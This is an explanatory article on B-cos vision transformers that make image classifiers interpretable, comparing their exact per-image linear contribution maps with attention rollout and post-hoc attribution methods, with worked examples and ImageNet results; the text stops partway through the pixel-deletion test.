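# Moritz Böhle's holistically explainable vision transformers

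## Why attention maps do not explain a vision transformer, and what B-cos networks offer

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by dividing it into regions and exchanging information between them over many layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and it has since replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. A ViT outputs a score for each class but does not explain the scores. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Fritz and Schiele proposed a version that does. They redesigned each part so that, for any one image, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplied by the pixels. This matrix shows how much each pixel adds to or subtracts from the score of a class. They called the explanations holistic because they cover every part of the model, whereas much earlier work on transformers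 had looked only at the attention layers.

### The parts of a vision transformer

The tokeniser turns an image into tokens, which are vectors that each represent one region. In the original design, the tokeniser is a single convolutional layer. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. Later models often use a small convolutional network instead because it makes training more stable. The layers that follow do not depend on the order of the tokens, so the model adds a learned position vector to each token.

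The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron. In the attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of each token's query with every token's key, and softmax converts the results into non-negative weights that sum to one for each query. These weights form the attention matrix. Each token's new content is the sum of all the values, weighted by its row of the matrix. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and another learned matrix combines their outputs. A skip connection then adds the result to the token that entered the block.

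The multi-layer perceptron processes each token separately through two linear layers with a nonlinear activation function between them, and it has its own skip connection. Normalisation before the attention layer and before the perceptron rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. After the last block, the classifier averages the tokens (some models use a special class token instead), and a linear layer produces one score per class.

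### What attention leaves out

Attention weights, laid over an image as a heat map, are a reasonable explanation in the first layer, where each token still stands for its own patch. In later layers, tokens already mix content from several patches, so the heat map can be misleading. Suppose there are two patches, and ignore skip connections. In layer one, token 1 gets 30% of its new content from itself and 70% from token 2, while token 2 gets all of its content from itself. In layer two, token 1 has an attention weight of 90% on itself. The heat map for layer two therefore highlights patch 1, although only 27% of the token's content came from patch 1 and 73% came from patch 2.

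Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compared attention weights with each word's influence on a six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured influence by blanking out each word in turn and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. Vision models also mix their tokens. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, took the features that DINOv3, a recent pretrained vision transformer, produces for one part of a bird and used them to predict attributes of another part. These features did almost as well as features from the right part. Some of that could come from real correlations, as when birds with dark heads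 also have dark wings. To separate these correlations from the effect of mixing, they also isolated the parts before the transformer could mix them, and the leakage between parts fell substantially.

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy for mixing was attention rollout. For each layer, rollout averages the attention matrices of all heads and blends the result half and half with the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection:

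A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

Rollout then multiplies these matrices together across the layers to trace the content of a late token back to the input patches. In the two-patch example, it assigns 62% to patch 1 and 38% to patch 2. On the verb task, it raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

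Attention rollout gives the attention branch and the skip connection equal weight. In a real block, the attention branch may be much stronger or weaker than the skip connection, depending on the value and merging matrices, which rollout ignores. It also ignores the perceptrons, the normalisation and the classifier. Without the classifier, it can't distinguish between classes, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat gets one map for both animals.

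*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reviewed the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions, which mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention layer. Critics had shown that very different attention weights can often be found that yield the same prediction. Defenders answered that this does not make attention useless, and proposed tests for when it can serve as an explanation. Bastings and Filippova sided with the critics when the aim is to find which inputs mattered most. They argued that attention weights describe only one point in the computation, while existing methods follow the whole path from input to output.

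Recent measurements on images mostly support them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. On a standard ViT, the brightest point of the rollout map fell inside the box around the object 64% of the time, against 61% for a random point. Rollout was also the most stable method tested, but stability matters little when the map is barely better than chance at locating the object. The strongest evidence for rollout comes from factory inspection. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, erased pixels from pictures of semiconductor wafers in order of the importance each method assigned them. The class score fell much faster for a small ViT with rollout than for three other networks with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method. But the order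 reversed when they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. Rollout also did worse than RISE, a method that uses only a model's outputs on masked images.

### Explaining afterwards, or by design

Rollout is a post-hoc method, which means it explains a model after it has been trained. Post-hoc methods are appealing because one can train the most accurate model available and explain it later. Some of them try to cover all the parts of a transformer. One such method improved on rollout, which Böhle and colleagues took as a sign that coverage matters.

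Explanations of a network's output are hard to check because nobody knows the true reasons behind it. Böhle's doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), describes a test with inputs that certain scores could not depend on. Some popular post-hoc methods still marked those inputs as important. The thesis defines an explanation as a simplified representation of a model that faithfully describes some aspect of it and answers a specific question in a way people easily understand. Faithfulness is how accurately the representation reflects that aspect. A gradient is faithful to what happens when a pixel changes slightly, but it need not show which pixels were most relevant to the decision, which is what Böhle wanted to know. His alternative is an inherent explanation, which is read directly from the model's computation.

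### One matrix for each image

A plain linear model explains itself in this sense. Its output is y = Wx, so each input contributes its own value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the output. Such models are too weak to classify photographs. A dynamic linear model keeps the same form but lets the matrix depend on the input:

y(x) = W(x)x

Attention already nearly fits this description. Once the attention matrix is fixed for an image, the new tokens are weighted sums of linear functions of the old ones. If every other layer has the same form, multiplying all the layer matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), the linear summary of the network for that image. The contribution map for class k is row k of W(x) multiplied entry by entry with the pixel values. It is a complete explanation, meaning its entries add up exactly to the class score.

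Exactness alone is easy to achieve, however. Most convolutional networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off, so only linear steps remain. In the tiny network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), both units are on at x = (3, 1) and the sum is x₁, so W(x) = (1, 0). At x = (1, 3), the first unit is off and W(x) = (0, 1). Real networks also contain bias terms, which leave a remainder b(x) that cannot be attributed to any pixel. Apart from that remainder, the matrix is exact, and its contribution map is the one produced by Input×Gradient, a familiar post-hoc method.

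Those maps are noisy and hard to read, but they do carry some information. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, 44% of the map's weight fell on the object for ResNet-50, a ReLU network, compared with 18% expected by chance and 58% for Grad-CAM. The maps are weak explanations because the network's weights are trained to classify images, not to show the class signal. In the later journal paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out that a linear classifier's weights need not resemble the relevant signal when distractors such as backgrounds are present. Imagine that one pixel holds the class signal plus the lighting of the scene, and a second pixel holds only the lighting. The best linear rule subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). The contribution map then shows the second pixel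 as evidence against the class, although that pixel contains no class signal.

### The B-cos transform

Böhle's answer was to make the weights point in the same direction as the input, a property he calls alignment. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, built networks, CoDA Networks for short, whose units compute a fresh weight vector from each input and cap its length at one. That took a new kind of layer. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found a simpler unit that can replace the linear and convolutional layers of existing networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. It keeps an ordinary weight vector w, rescales it to length one (written ŵ), and computes

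output = ŵ·x × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input x and the weights w, and the designer chooses B. With B = 1, the second factor equals 1 and the unit is linear. A larger B shrinks the output whenever x and w point in different directions.

Suppose a B-cos unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2 receives the input x = (3, 4). The input has length 5, the product ŵ·x is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, where a linear unit would give 3. The input (5, 0), which has the same length but points along the weights, gives 5, the maximum for that length. The unit is also dynamic linear. For x = (3, 4), its effective weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and the contributions are (1.8, 0).

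The second entry contributes zero to the sum but still affects the output, because it increases the angle between the input and the weights. Setting that entry to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3. A contribution map therefore shows exactly how the score adds up for a given input, but not what would happen if a pixel changed, since W(x) would change too.

### Why training aligns the weights

The B-cos transform gives a larger output when a unit's weights align with its input, and the loss function, binary cross-entropy, trains the network to increase that alignment. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It penalises a low probability for the correct class and high probabilities for the others, and the penalty keeps falling as the correct class's score rises. An ordinary network can raise that score by making its weights longer, but a B-cos unit's weights always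 have length one, so its output never exceeds the length of its input and equals that length only under perfect alignment. The network's output for each image therefore has an upper limit, which it reaches only if every unit in every layer aligns with its input.

The network uses the same learned weights for all training images, so no unit can match every image perfectly. Training leads the units to match patterns that recur within a class. Matching patterns common to all classes helps little, because it would also raise the scores of the wrong classes.

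In the lighting example, a signal of 1 and lighting of 1 give the input (2, 1). A B-cos unit with B = 2 then outputs only 0.22 if its weights are in the direction (1, −1), but 2.24 if they are in the direction (2, 1). Böhle and colleagues saw the same shift in a toy problem with a target group of points and one other group. The best weights of a linear unit changed with the position of the other group, whereas with a large B they pointed at the target group wherever the other group lay. The drawback is that the unit no longer cancels the lighting. For the input (1, 1), which has lighting but no signal, the weights (1, −1) give exactly zero, while the aligned weights still give 1.27. In the journal paper, accuracy on small images fell slightly as B grew.

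### Showing the matrix in colour

Because the weights align with the pixels, one can draw a row of W(x) as a colour image, but only if a pixel's direction alone determines its colour. With the usual three channels, an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) and a pure red one (1, 0, 0) point in the same direction. The networks therefore receive six numbers per pixel: [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b]. This puts the same two pixels about 48 degrees apart. The supplement to the 2022 paper by Böhle and colleagues adds that a black pixel is all zeros in the three-channel code, so it can never contribute to a score, and training would favour bright regions. In the six-channel code, the values of every pixel add up to 3.

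To draw the picture, Böhle and colleagues rescale the two weights in each pair, such as those for r and 1−r, so that they sum to one. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a red value of 0.75. The length of a pixel's weight vector determines its opacity. The colour images in these papers show only pixels with a positive contribution, so they leave out the evidence against a class, which the full contribution map includes.

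### From convolutions to transformers

In July 2022, Computer Vision News (2022) reported from CVPR that Böhle and his colleagues were already extending the approach to vision transformers. The paper of January 2023 lists three conditions that any layer must meet for the alignment argument to hold: its output must have an upper bound, it must reach that bound only when its weights align with its input, and the length of its output must affect the final score. Standard attention layers meet none of these conditions. Their value and merging matrices can grow without limit, so large outputs do not require alignment, and the normalisation step erases the length of its input.

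## The January 2023 design, part by part

B-cos transforms meet all three conditions, so Böhle and colleagues used them to replace the transformer's linear layers that carry image content. They also removed or moved any step that erased the length of the signal, because after such a step, a well-aligned early layer adds no more to the score than a badly aligned one.

### The tokeniser

The tokeniser is a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that the same group had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Böhle and colleagues cut this network after 13, 38 or 87 layers and froze it, so training changed only the parts after the cut. This saved computation and let them try many combinations. They also trained some of the models in full, with comparable results. They picked DenseNet-121 because its B-cos and ordinary versions are equally accurate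 on ImageNet, which gives both kinds of transformer an equal start.

An early cut leaves a finer grid of features than a late one. To give all versions the same number of tokens, a trained B-cos convolution after the cut merges 4×4 blocks of positions if the cut is after 13 layers and 2×2 blocks if it is after 38. It leaves the grid size unchanged if the cut is after 87. Each token is a vector of 192, 384 or 768 numbers for the Tiny, Small and Base transformers, respectively.

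Every layer of the tokeniser is a B-cos layer, so the three conditions hold and each token equals a matrix times the pixels. In the original ViT, a token starts out as one square patch, but here, after 87 convolutional layers, it depends on pixels from an area far wider than its own place in the grid. An explanation that stopped at the tokens would therefore be much less useful here than in the original ViT.

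### The perceptrons and the classifier

In each perceptron block, Böhle and colleagues replaced both linear layers with B-cos transforms, which bound the block's output so that it reaches its maximum only when the weights align with the input. They dropped the normalisation because it erases the length of the token vector. They also dropped GELU, the smooth activation function usually used between the two layers. The block doesn't need GELU to prevent the two layers from collapsing into a single linear layer, because a B-cos transform with B above 1 is already nonlinear.

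They added MaxOut, which gives each neuron two units and passes on only the larger output. Take the input (3, 4) with B = 2. A unit with weights (1, 0) gives 1.8, and a unit with weights (0, 1) gives 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. MaxOut passes on 3.2, and the neuron's effective weights for this input are (0, 0.8). For another input the first unit might win. For any one image, though, the choice is settled, and the block is still a matrix times its input:

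perceptron block = (M₂L₂M₁L₁ + I) × tokens

L₁ and L₂ are the effective matrices of the two B-cos transforms, M₁ and M₂ select the winning units, and the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection. MaxOut doubles the number of weights in these layers.

The classifier averages the tokens and applies one B-cos transform with an output for each class, this time without MaxOut. The transform replaces a linear layer whose outputs had no upper bound.

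Without normalisation, little of the signal may be left after many layers, because B-cos transforms shrink badly aligned signals. Böhle and colleagues compensated with fixed multipliers after each B-cos layer, larger for larger models, and divided the final output by 1,000. They then added the same constant, log(0.01/0.99) or about −4.6, to every class score, so that an output of zero corresponds to a probability of 1%. The pixel contributions add up to the score before this constant is added. Leaving it out is harmless because it is the same for every class and image.

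### Attention

For token i, one attention head computes

output_i = Σ_j A_ij V p_j

Here p_j is token j, V is the value matrix, and A_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. With the shares fixed, the output is a sum of tokens, each multiplied by its own matrix A_ij V. This is already the dynamic linear form, but the resulting summary would not align with the image.

The attention weights can't inflate the output, because a weighted average of the values can't be longer than the longest value. The value matrix V and the matrix U that merges the heads have no such limit, so Böhle and colleagues replaced both with B-cos transforms followed by MaxOut. The query and key matrices, which stayed ordinary linear layers, affect the output only through the softmax, so they can't inflate it either.

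Normalisation was harder to deal with. A standard block applies LayerNorm before the attention head computes queries, keys and values, so the values don't depend on the length of the tokens. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant, so part of the output can't be attributed to any pixel.

Removing it doesn't work either, because the softmax needs inputs of moderate size. Suppose the dot products of a query with two keys are 1 and 3. Softmax turns them into shares of 12% and 88%. If the tokens become three times as long, both the query and the keys triple, so the dot products become 9 and 27, and the smaller share falls to about two in a hundred million. At such extremes, a small change in the weights hardly changes the shares, so the gradients used in training almost vanish.

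The solution was to normalise only where it is needed. The head computes its queries and keys from normalised tokens and its values from the raw ones:

A = softmax(scores from normalised tokens)
output_i = Σ_j A_ij V(p_j) p_j

V(p_j) is the effective matrix of the B-cos transform for token j. The length of each token now passes through the values to the next layer, and LayerNorm's constant affects only the shares. The whole attention block, including the merging step and the skip connection, is again one matrix for each image.

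### Telling the model where things are

The position vectors that an ordinary ViT adds to its tokens work poorly with B-cos layers. Suppose (1, 0) represents an eye, and the position vectors are (0, 1) at the top of the image and (0, −1) at the bottom. An eye at the top becomes (1, 1), and an eye at the bottom becomes (1, −1). An ordinary linear unit with weights (1, 0) gives 1 in both places. A B-cos unit with the same weights and B = 2 gives only 0.71 in both places, because the position vector has turned the token away from the weights. If the unit's weights point along (1, 1) instead, it gives 1.41 for an eye at the top but 0 for an eye at the bottom.

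With position vectors, training for alignment would favour units that detect specific content in a specific place, and Böhle and colleagues feared that such a model would generalise poorly. Böhle adds in his thesis that part of the class score then comes from the position vectors, so the contributions of the image alone no longer add up to the full score.

The 2023 design leaves the tokens alone and puts the information about position into the attention matrix. Each head in each layer learns a table T, called an attention prior, with one entry for every pair of token positions. If R is the table of dot products between queries and keys, the two versions are

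additive: A = softmax(R + T)
multiplicative: A = softmax(R) × softmax(T), entry by entry

Others had already used the additive prior. It takes the softmax of a sum, which equals the product of the two terms' softmaxes, rescaled so that each row sums to one. The multiplicative prior omits the rescaling, so each row's total depends on how much the content and position weights overlap.

Suppose two tokens get shares of 0.9 and 0.1 from a query based on content. If the table's shares for their positions are also 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.81 and 0.01, which total 0.82. If the table's shares are reversed, both products are 0.09, and the total is 0.18. The head's output is therefore much weaker when content and position conflict. The additive prior would rescale both rows to total one, so the head would pass on an average at full strength even then. Because the product of two shares is generally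 small, Böhle and colleagues raised the fixed multipliers by another factor of ten in these models.

### The whole model as one product

For a model with L blocks, the linear summary is the following product, read from right to left:

W(x) = W_class × (W_MLP,L × W_att,L) × … × (W_MLP,1 × W_att,1) × W_tokens

The supplement to the 2023 paper compares this product with attention rollout, which has the same structure but lacks most of the factors.

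| Part of the model | Factor in W(x) | Factor in attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Effective matrix of the B-cos DenseNet | Identity |
| Attention block | Attention matrix of each head, with its value and merging matrices, plus the skip connection | Average of the heads' attention matrices, blended with the identity |
| Perceptron block | Two B-cos transforms with MaxOut, plus the skip connection | Identity |
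| Classifier | Averaging and one B-cos transform | Identity |

Böhle and colleagues describe their method as a way to "fill the blanks" in rollout, which produces the same map for every class. Rollout also leaves out the tokeniser, so it can assign importance only to tokens, not pixels. Because attention matrices contain no negative numbers, their product can't show evidence against a class.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let there be two tokens, each a single number, with values 3 and 1. The first token gives 75% of its attention to itself and 25% to the second, and a skip connection adds its old value. In one dimension, a B-cos unit can only keep its input or flip its sign; let the value unit keep it, and leave out MaxOut, the merging step and the fixed multipliers. The new first token is

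3 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5

The linear summary is the row (1.75, 0.25), and the contributions are 1.75 × 3 = 5.25 and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which add up exactly to the output. Rollout assigns 0.875 and 0.125 to the two tokens, the same ratio as the row, because the parts it ignores have no effect here. If the value unit flips the sign, the output drops to 0.5 and the contributions become 0.75 and −0.25, so the second token lowers the output. Rollout still assigns 0.875 and 0.125.

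### How far the explanation is holistic

In the version that keeps the sign, the second token might rise from 1 to 2 and also attract more attention, so that the shares become 0.5 and 0.5. The output is still 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5. The old summary, applied to the new values, gives 1.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75, because it includes the gain from the larger second token but not the loss from the attention that moved away from the first. The new image has its own summary, (1.5, 0.5), which is again exact, with contributions of 4.5 and 1.

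W(x) covers the whole model in the sense that every part supplies a factor. But the attention shares enter the product as already computed numbers, and the query and key matrices and attention priors that determine them have no factors of their own. A region of the image could therefore shift attention towards the decisive token and get almost no credit, as long as little of its own content reached the output. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to the cosines in the B-cos transforms and the selections in MaxOut.

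Researchers who study ordinary transformers disagree about whether an explanation should treat attention this way. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, recommended it for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. They showed that when inputs are multiplied by ordinary gradients, the contributions in an attention head generally don't add up to the total score, because each token affects both the content and the attention weights. In LayerNorm, almost all of the score is lost. Holding the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor constant makes the contributions add up again, but gives the queries a relevance of zero.

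Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argued that treating the shares as constant keeps an explanation from assigning any credit to the queries and keys, which makes it less faithful and prevents study of the inside of the attention layer. Their own method divides the credit for each product of share and value equally between the two, then traces the share's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. To compare methods, they removed parts of the input in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured the gap between the effects on the model's output. For Llama 2, a language model, predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, their method scored 10.93 and the constant-share method 7.85.

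On a standard ViT, however, the two methods scored 6.19 and 6.06 when both used the same rule to reduce noise in the other layers. That rule mattered far more than the treatment of attention, since the constant-share method scored 2.53 without it. Achtibat and colleagues themselves advise skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

Tracing credit through the softmax can also make attributions less accurate. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues removed words one at a time from the input of BERT, an older language model, and measured how much the output changed. On short film reviews, the constant-share method correlated with the measured changes at 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. AttnLRP had no advantage even though the test lets attention shift freely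 after each removal, which might be expected to favour a method that tracks attention. The benefit of holding the shares constant came mostly from the middle and later layers.

Part of the problem is that there is no neutral way to split a product. You et al. illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Under the equal-split rule, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the first two are multiplied first, and 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero reduces the product by the full 24.

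None of these experiments used B-cos networks, so they are evidence about the principle more than about the 2023 model. They suggest that constant shares do little harm when the aim is to rank image regions by importance. They don't address the complaint that the causes of attention go unexplained.

One could answer that complaint with the distinction in Böhle's thesis between the features most relevant to a decision and those to which the model is most sensitive. In the two-token example, the second token supplied 0.25 of the original output, but raising it to 2 did not change the output. A contribution map is meant to show only the first of these facts. This is a good defence against the objection that W(x) fails to predict the effect of a change, but a weaker one against the complaint about causes. If a patch is the reason 75% of the attention went to the first token, most people would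 say the patch was relevant to the decision, even if its own content contributed little. The name "holistic" fits the path that content takes from the pixels to the score, but is misleading if a reader takes it to include the reasons for that path.

Böhle and colleagues are more cautious about explainability in the 2023 paper than its title suggests. In the ethics statement, they warn that explanations which seem meaningful for single images could create a "false sense of security" about how well one understands the model, and that they can give no formal guarantees for its behaviour on unseen inputs. They also list as a limitation that each map explains one classification and does not directly reveal which features the model relies on across a whole dataset. To find those features, they propose combining B-cos transformers with methods that look for them over many images.

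## What the January 2023 experiments found

Böhle and colleagues tested the design on ImageNet to see whether it lowers accuracy and whether its contribution maps are better than post-hoc explanations. They combined each transformer size (Tiny, Small and Base) with the first 13, 38 or 87 layers of the frozen DenseNet-121, which gave nine B-cos models. As baselines, they trained nine ordinary ViTs on an ordinary frozen DenseNet-121.

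Every model trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), with the same image size, random distortions and learning rate. The B-cos models used binary cross-entropy as the loss function, and the alignment argument depends on this choice. The ordinary models used the more common softmax cross-entropy, which makes the classes compete for a fixed total probability. The B-cos models trained on batches of 256 images and the ordinary models on batches of 1,024, because the ordinary models did better with larger batches.

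### Accuracy

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which each model's top class was correct. The B-cos models in it use the multiplicative attention prior.

| Transformer | Backbone layers | Ordinary ViT | B-cos ViT | B-cos ViT without MaxOut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 13 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| Tiny | 38 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| Tiny | 87 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 73.7 |
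| Small | 13 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Small | 38 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| Small | 87 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Base | 13 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| Base | 38 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Base | 87 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 76.8 |

With MaxOut, the B-cos model was ahead in eight of the nine pairs, by 1.0 to 2.3 points, and 0.3 points behind in the other. (For the ordinary Tiny model with 38 backbone layers, the supplement gives 72.8 instead of 72.1, which doesn't change the order.)

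Some of this lead could come from the extra weights that MaxOut adds. Without MaxOut, the Tiny models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points and fell behind the ordinary models at every backbone depth. The Small models lost 0.5 to 1.5 points, which left them between 0.3 points behind and 1.2 points ahead. The Base models hardly changed and kept a lead of more than two points. The extra weights therefore matter for the smaller models but don't explain the Base models' lead.

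The multiplicative attention prior made a larger difference. With 87 backbone layers, replacing the additive prior with the multiplicative one raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.6% for Tiny, from 74.3% to 76.6% for Small and from 73.9% to 76.7% for Base. All three models with the additive prior were less accurate than the matching ordinary ViTs, so at this depth the B-cos design needed the multiplicative prior to reach comparable accuracy.

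This result only partly fits the reasoning behind the priors, which was to keep position out of the tokens. The additive prior also does that, but it was at most 0.8 points better than position vectors, and no better for the Small model. Most of the gain came from multiplying the two sets of shares. Böhle and colleagues suggest that multiplication separates content from position more cleanly, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The models with the multiplicative prior also had fixed multipliers ten times as large, which complicates the comparison. In preliminary experiments, the multiplicative prior did not significantly benefit ordinary ViTs.

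Böhle and colleagues warn against reading too much into the accuracy figures, because ViTs are very sensitive to data augmentation, the length of training and regularisation. The ordinary Base models were at most 0.1 points more accurate than the ordinary Small ones and sometimes less accurate, which suggests that this training recipe didn't make use of their extra capacity. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, list a publicly available ordinary ViT of Base size with an accuracy of 81.4%. Its tokeniser and training history are different, so the comparison isn't direct, but it shows that the experiments compared the two designs well below the accuracy that ordinary ViTs can reach. The experiments support the claim that B-cos layers don't reduce accuracy under a short, simple training recipe, but they don't show whether this holds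 under a better one.

### The effect of moving the normalisation

Böhle and colleagues also tested the changes to the attention layer separately. They trained Small B-cos transformers with three kinds of attention: the standard layer, a layer with the normalisation moved to the queries and keys but with B = 1 in the value and merging steps, and the full design, which also moves the normalisation but uses B = 2 in those steps. Both versions with the moved normalisation were clearly more accurate than the standard one, especially on the shallower backbones.

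The lengths of the vectors explain why. In the standard layer, LayerNorm gives the values a moderate length, but the skip connection carries the raw tokens, which no other layer normalises. With the 13-layer backbone, the vectors from the skip connection were on average about 100,000 times as long as the output of the attention layer. Adding that output therefore changed the tokens very little, and they exchanged hardly any information. The attention maps of these models also had little visible structure, presumably because improving them would have done little to reduce the training loss. In the full design, the two vectors had similar lengths.

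LayerNorm has a learned scale, so in principle the standard layer could have made its value vectors longer. But the same scale also applies to the queries and keys, and large queries and keys make the softmax too extreme. Moving the normalisation removes this conflict. The change that Böhle and colleagues needed for the linear summary thus also improved accuracy, at least in a network without normalisation elsewhere.

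Accuracy was similar with B = 1 and B = 2 in the value and merging steps. With B = 1, these steps are linear, but the model's other layers still use B = 2. Böhle and colleagues judged that those layers provided enough alignment, but they compared the resulting maps only on example images and reported no localisation scores for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the B-cos transforms inside the attention layer improve the explanations.

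### The grid pointing game

The first test of the explanations was the grid pointing game. Böhle and colleagues put four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid, computed an explanation for each of the four classes, and measured how much of the positive evidence fell in the right cell:

localisation score = positive contributions in the correct cell / positive contributions in the whole grid

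A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its evidence evenly scores 0.25. The test used 250 grids, built from the images that each model classified most confidently. A grid of four full-size images measures 448 by 448 pixels, but the transformers accept only 224 by 224, because their position information is tied to a fixed number of tokens. Böhle and colleagues therefore halved each grid's width and height, leaving each image with a quarter of its usual pixels.

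Böhle and his colleagues compared the inherent maps with six post-hoc methods on the same B-cos models. Three were made for transformers: last-layer attention, attention rollout, and GradSAM, which combines attention weights with their gradients. The other three were Input×Gradient, an adapted Grad-CAM, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the image. They also tested two forms of LRP, but only on the ordinary ViTs, because no LRP rules existed for B-cos transformers.

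The inherent maps had the highest localisation scores for all nine B-cos models. On average, they scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best post-hoc method on those models. They also scored 2.32 times as high as Integrated Gradients did on the ordinary ViTs, where it was the best method.

### Four classes in one image

One of the grids contains a black swan, a forklift, a digital clock and a lion. Böhle and colleagues explained it with a Base transformer on 38 backbone layers. The linear summary gives a different map for each of the four classes.

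| Class | Sum of positive contributions |
|---|---|
| Black swan | 13.6 |
| Digital clock | 7.0 |
| Lion | 5.2 |
| Forklift | 3.3 |

The model's positive evidence for the swan was about four times its positive evidence for the forklift. This difference isn't visible if each map has its own colour scale, because the strongest pixels in every map then look equally strong. With a common scale for all four maps, the forklift map is visibly paler. Anyone comparing maps for different classes therefore needs to know how they were scaled.

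The totals leave out negative contributions, so they are not the class scores. They also don't affect the localisation score, which is the share of positive evidence that falls in the correct cell. If 2.2 of the forklift's 3.3 fell in the forklift cell, the score would be 67%. The swan would need about 9.1 of its 13.6 in the correct cell for the same score. A model can therefore do well in the game on a class for which it has little evidence, and evidence against a class doesn't affect the result.

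Böhle and colleagues also found the maps visually convincing and more detailed than the post-hoc ones. The study had no human participants, so this is the researchers' own judgement of example images. They didn't test whether the maps help other people understand or predict what the model does.

### What the localisation scores mean

The ratio of 2.47 compares the inherent maps with rollout, which can't do well on this test. Rollout gives the same map for all four classes, and the shares of that map in the four cells add up to one, so its average score over the classes must be exactly 25%, whatever the map looks like. The inherent maps therefore scored about 62% on average (2.47 × 25%), and the ratio of 2.32 implies about 27% for the best method on ordinary ViTs. Since rollout was the best post-hoc method on the B-cos models, the other five averaged no more than 25% there.

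The post-hoc methods located the classes about as well as an evenly spread map would, and only the inherent maps located them well. This is a success for the B-cos design, but the ratios mainly measure how much better the inherent maps are than chance, rather than how much better they are than a strong alternative method.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out that this game does not guarantee that a model uses only the correct cell. In one of their grids, two cells contain dogs of different breeds, and features of one dog raise the score for the other's breed. A map that marks both dogs loses points even though it may describe the model correctly.

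Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter test for convolutional networks, in which each cell has its own classifier with no connection to the other cells. Any evidence outside the correct cell is then certainly wrong. At the pixel level, Input×Gradient and similar methods did poorly on the ordinary grid, placing positive evidence outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. The same methods were nearly perfect on the disconnected version, because the gradient of a score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero.

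The grid pointing game measures whether a model and its explanation together separate the classes in space, so a low score doesn't prove that the explanation misrepresents the model. The game is useful for B-cos transformers because their explanation maps are exact by construction but could still have been as unreadable as those of a ReLU network.

If the inherent maps put 62% of the positive evidence in the correct cell, pixels in the wrong cells supplied the other 38%. With a post-hoc method, such a result could be a fault of the explanation, but the inherent maps are complete and exact. Possible reasons for the evidence from the wrong cells include features that several classes share and backbone layers that mix pixels across the borders between cells. The small images and the unusual layout may also have contributed, since the models had trained on single photographs.

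### Deleting pixels

The second test, pixel perturbation, checks whether an explanation ranks pixels correctly by importance. Böhle and colleagues deleted up to 25% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the model's confidence in the correct class at nine evenly spaced points. With a good ranking, confidence falls quickly in the first case and hardly at all in the second, so the area between the two confidence curves is large.

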